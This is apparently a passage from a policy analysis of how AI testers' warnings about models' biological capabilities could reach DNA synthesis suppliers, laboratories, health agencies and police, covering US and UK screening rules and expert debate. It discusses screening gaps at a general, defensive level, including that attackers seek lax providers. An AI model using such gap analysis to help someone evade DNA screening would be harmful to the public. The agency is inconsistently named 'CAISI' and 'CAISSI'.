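**DNA synthesis companies** make DNA to order for laboratories. They can compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer is a real laboratory with a good reason to order it. After a warning, they can have staff review more orders by hand and ask new customers for more evidence. They cannot see what customers do with the DNA or stop people who get material another way. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without ordering it.

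**Laboratories and equipment suppliers** can tighten access to rooms and materials, check their stocks and verify buyers. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must already register with the government and report any loss or theft. British laboratories must notify the Home Office that they hold such pathogens under a 2001 anti-terrorism law, and the police can require them to improve security.

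**Health and preparedness agencies** look for outbreaks, keep stocks of medicine and pay for vaccines. In the United States, these include the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the preparedness agency ASPR. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) does much of this work in Britain. Better defences against a deliberate outbreak usually help against natural ones too, so money spent on them is unlikely to be wasted if the warning proves mistaken.

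**Law enforcement** can investigate a person but not a model, so the FBI or British counter-terrorism police need some sign that a particular person intends harm. A warning about a model can help them decide how seriously to take a suspicious order or a tip about a home laboratory.

### Which screening rules are mandatory?

The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

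To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with NIST-verified software, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines must run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

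The policy replaces a 2024 framework that also applied only to federally funded buyers but relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who called the move to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found some key wording vague. Gronvall noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, and that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back old ones.

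The British government issued guidance in October 2024 asking suppliers to screen orders and customers. The guidance is voluntary, and no British law appears to require screening yet. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could still spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

Congress could close the American gap. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bill from Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar that would make screening mandatory for every company selling to American customers. According to NTI, major American synthesis companies support a law covering the whole market because responsible firms now compete with others that don't pay for screening. In June, researchers, former White House officials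 and others called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

Wide coverage matters because an attacker needs only one careless provider. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets goals for 2030 that include more than 80% of providers screening orders and customers, and 90% correctly identifying dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If providers reached exactly those figures, a dangerous order sent to one at random would have about a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) of detection. A careful attacker would not choose at random, so Monrad and colleagues also want to make it hard to tell which providers are lax.

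### The routes from the testers to the defenders

UK AISI says it shares its chemical and biological findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments. It does not mention sharing them with DNA suppliers or laboratories, and CAISI has no published procedure for contacting them.

| Defender | Route from CAISSI | Route from UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis companies | Possibly through NIST's new work on screening; otherwise personal contact | Personal contact, or officials who know the industry |
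| Laboratories and equipment suppliers | No known channel, though NIH could contact the laboratories it funds | No known channel; UKHSA or safety regulators could pass on a warning |
| Health and preparedness agencies | Formal link to NIH through TRAINS; no published link to CDC or ASPR | Shares findings with British officials, but publishes no procedure |
| Law enforcement | The FBI accepts reports from anyone; no dedicated channel is known | Through officials or direct contact with the police |

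The American route to DNA suppliers could become the best of these. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences, write the screening standards and test the screening software by trying to fool it. CAISI is part of NIST, so its staff could tell colleagues about an AI model's new ability, and those colleagues could update the standards without telling every supplier why. The policy does not appear to require CAISI to share these warnings, so NIST should add a written requirement.

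The clearest formal channel runs to federal authorities such as the FBI. Under the new policy, verified screening services will report flagged orders to them directly, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. The FBI also has a weapons of mass destruction coordinator in each field office. If a model has helped someone prepare a dangerous order, the FBI may therefore learn about the order without hearing that CAISSI had warned about the model.

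CDC can send urgent alerts to state and local health departments and doctors through its Health Alert Network, but these alerts normally describe a disease or a danger to patients. Before sending one about an AI model, CDC would have to decide what doctors should do differently because the model exists.

Personal contacts fill many of the gaps, but they are lost when people leave. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that the administration is reviving biosecurity work years after cutting the departments responsible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the American system is structurally unable to detect and respond to some threats. Before the next warning, CAISI and UK AISI could improve matters cheaply by each naming a biological contact and agreeing on secure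 ways to communicate with perhaps 20 suppliers and agencies.

### A week or a year

Within a week of a warning, a DNA supplier could lower the threshold at which staff review an order. For example, a supplier that receives 5,000 orders a week and normally reviews 1% of them would have 150 extra reviews a week if it raised that share to 4%. At 40 minutes each, they would take 100 hours, the weekly work of two and a half full-time employees. The supplier could keep this up only for a while, and honest customers would wait longer. A confidential briefing on the type of sequence involved would let it concentrate on far fewer orders.

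The supplier could also search its records for past orders that now look suspicious. Laboratories could check their stocks, review who has keys, and tell staff whom to call about an odd request. The FBI could brief its coordinators. A health agency could check its supplies and ask its laboratories what they could detect, but it could do little more without knowing which disease to expect.

With a year's warning, makers of screening software could update and test it, and laboratories could replace old benchtop machines. Health agencies could buy protective equipment and extend their monitoring for unusual outbreaks. They could also prepare vaccine designs for likely families of viruses, though they probably could not finish a vaccine for a disease that was still unknown. Even with enormous funding, the first well-tested COVID-19 vaccine took nearly 11 months to be authorised after the virus's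 genetic sequence was published.

Britain has started some of this longer-term work. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect threats earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments. It will work with UKHSA, the animal health agency, the defence laboratory Dstl and the medicines regulator. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, but mostly in computing, credits for using their models and technical support, which will not pay for laboratory staff. The announcement gives the new body no role in receiving warnings from UK AISI, though the body would be a sensible recipient.

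### Are biological warnings premature?

Some experts doubt that today's tests can support a warning at all. Turner (2026), who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, stresses in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* that test results are far from an estimate of real-world risk. A model may answer questions about viruses, but an attacker would also have to obtain materials, keep cells alive and avoid the police. The best laboratory trial found no significant gain on its main outcome. Warnings based on test scores also tend to omit who might attack, with what and when, so a hospital manager who received one every few months would soon ignore them.

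Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate. She did not apply this argument to warnings, but if governments should spend the money anyway, a report about another capable model may not change any decision.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that a lack of laboratory experience is a poor safeguard. They and their co-authors have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, and they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. People can learn such skills quickly. More than half of the novices without AI learned cell culture in eight weeks. Jia and colleagues work at SecureBio, which builds biological tests and assesses models for developers, so they have some stake in the argument. But the review of the trial's notebooks supports them, because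 it traced many failures to bad advice that newer models may not repeat.

The sceptics are right about warnings to hospitals, because doctors can't do anything useful with a high score on a knowledge test, and nearly every strong open-weight model now has one. The same score can still justify NIST checking its screening standards or CAISSI paying for a laboratory trial, since neither would alarm the public or cost much if the danger turned out to be small. If novices in that trial then made large gains, the result should go to suppliers, the FBI and health agencies within days, even without a named disease or suspect, because many of the defences take a year to build and anyone with the weights could start misusing the model immediately.
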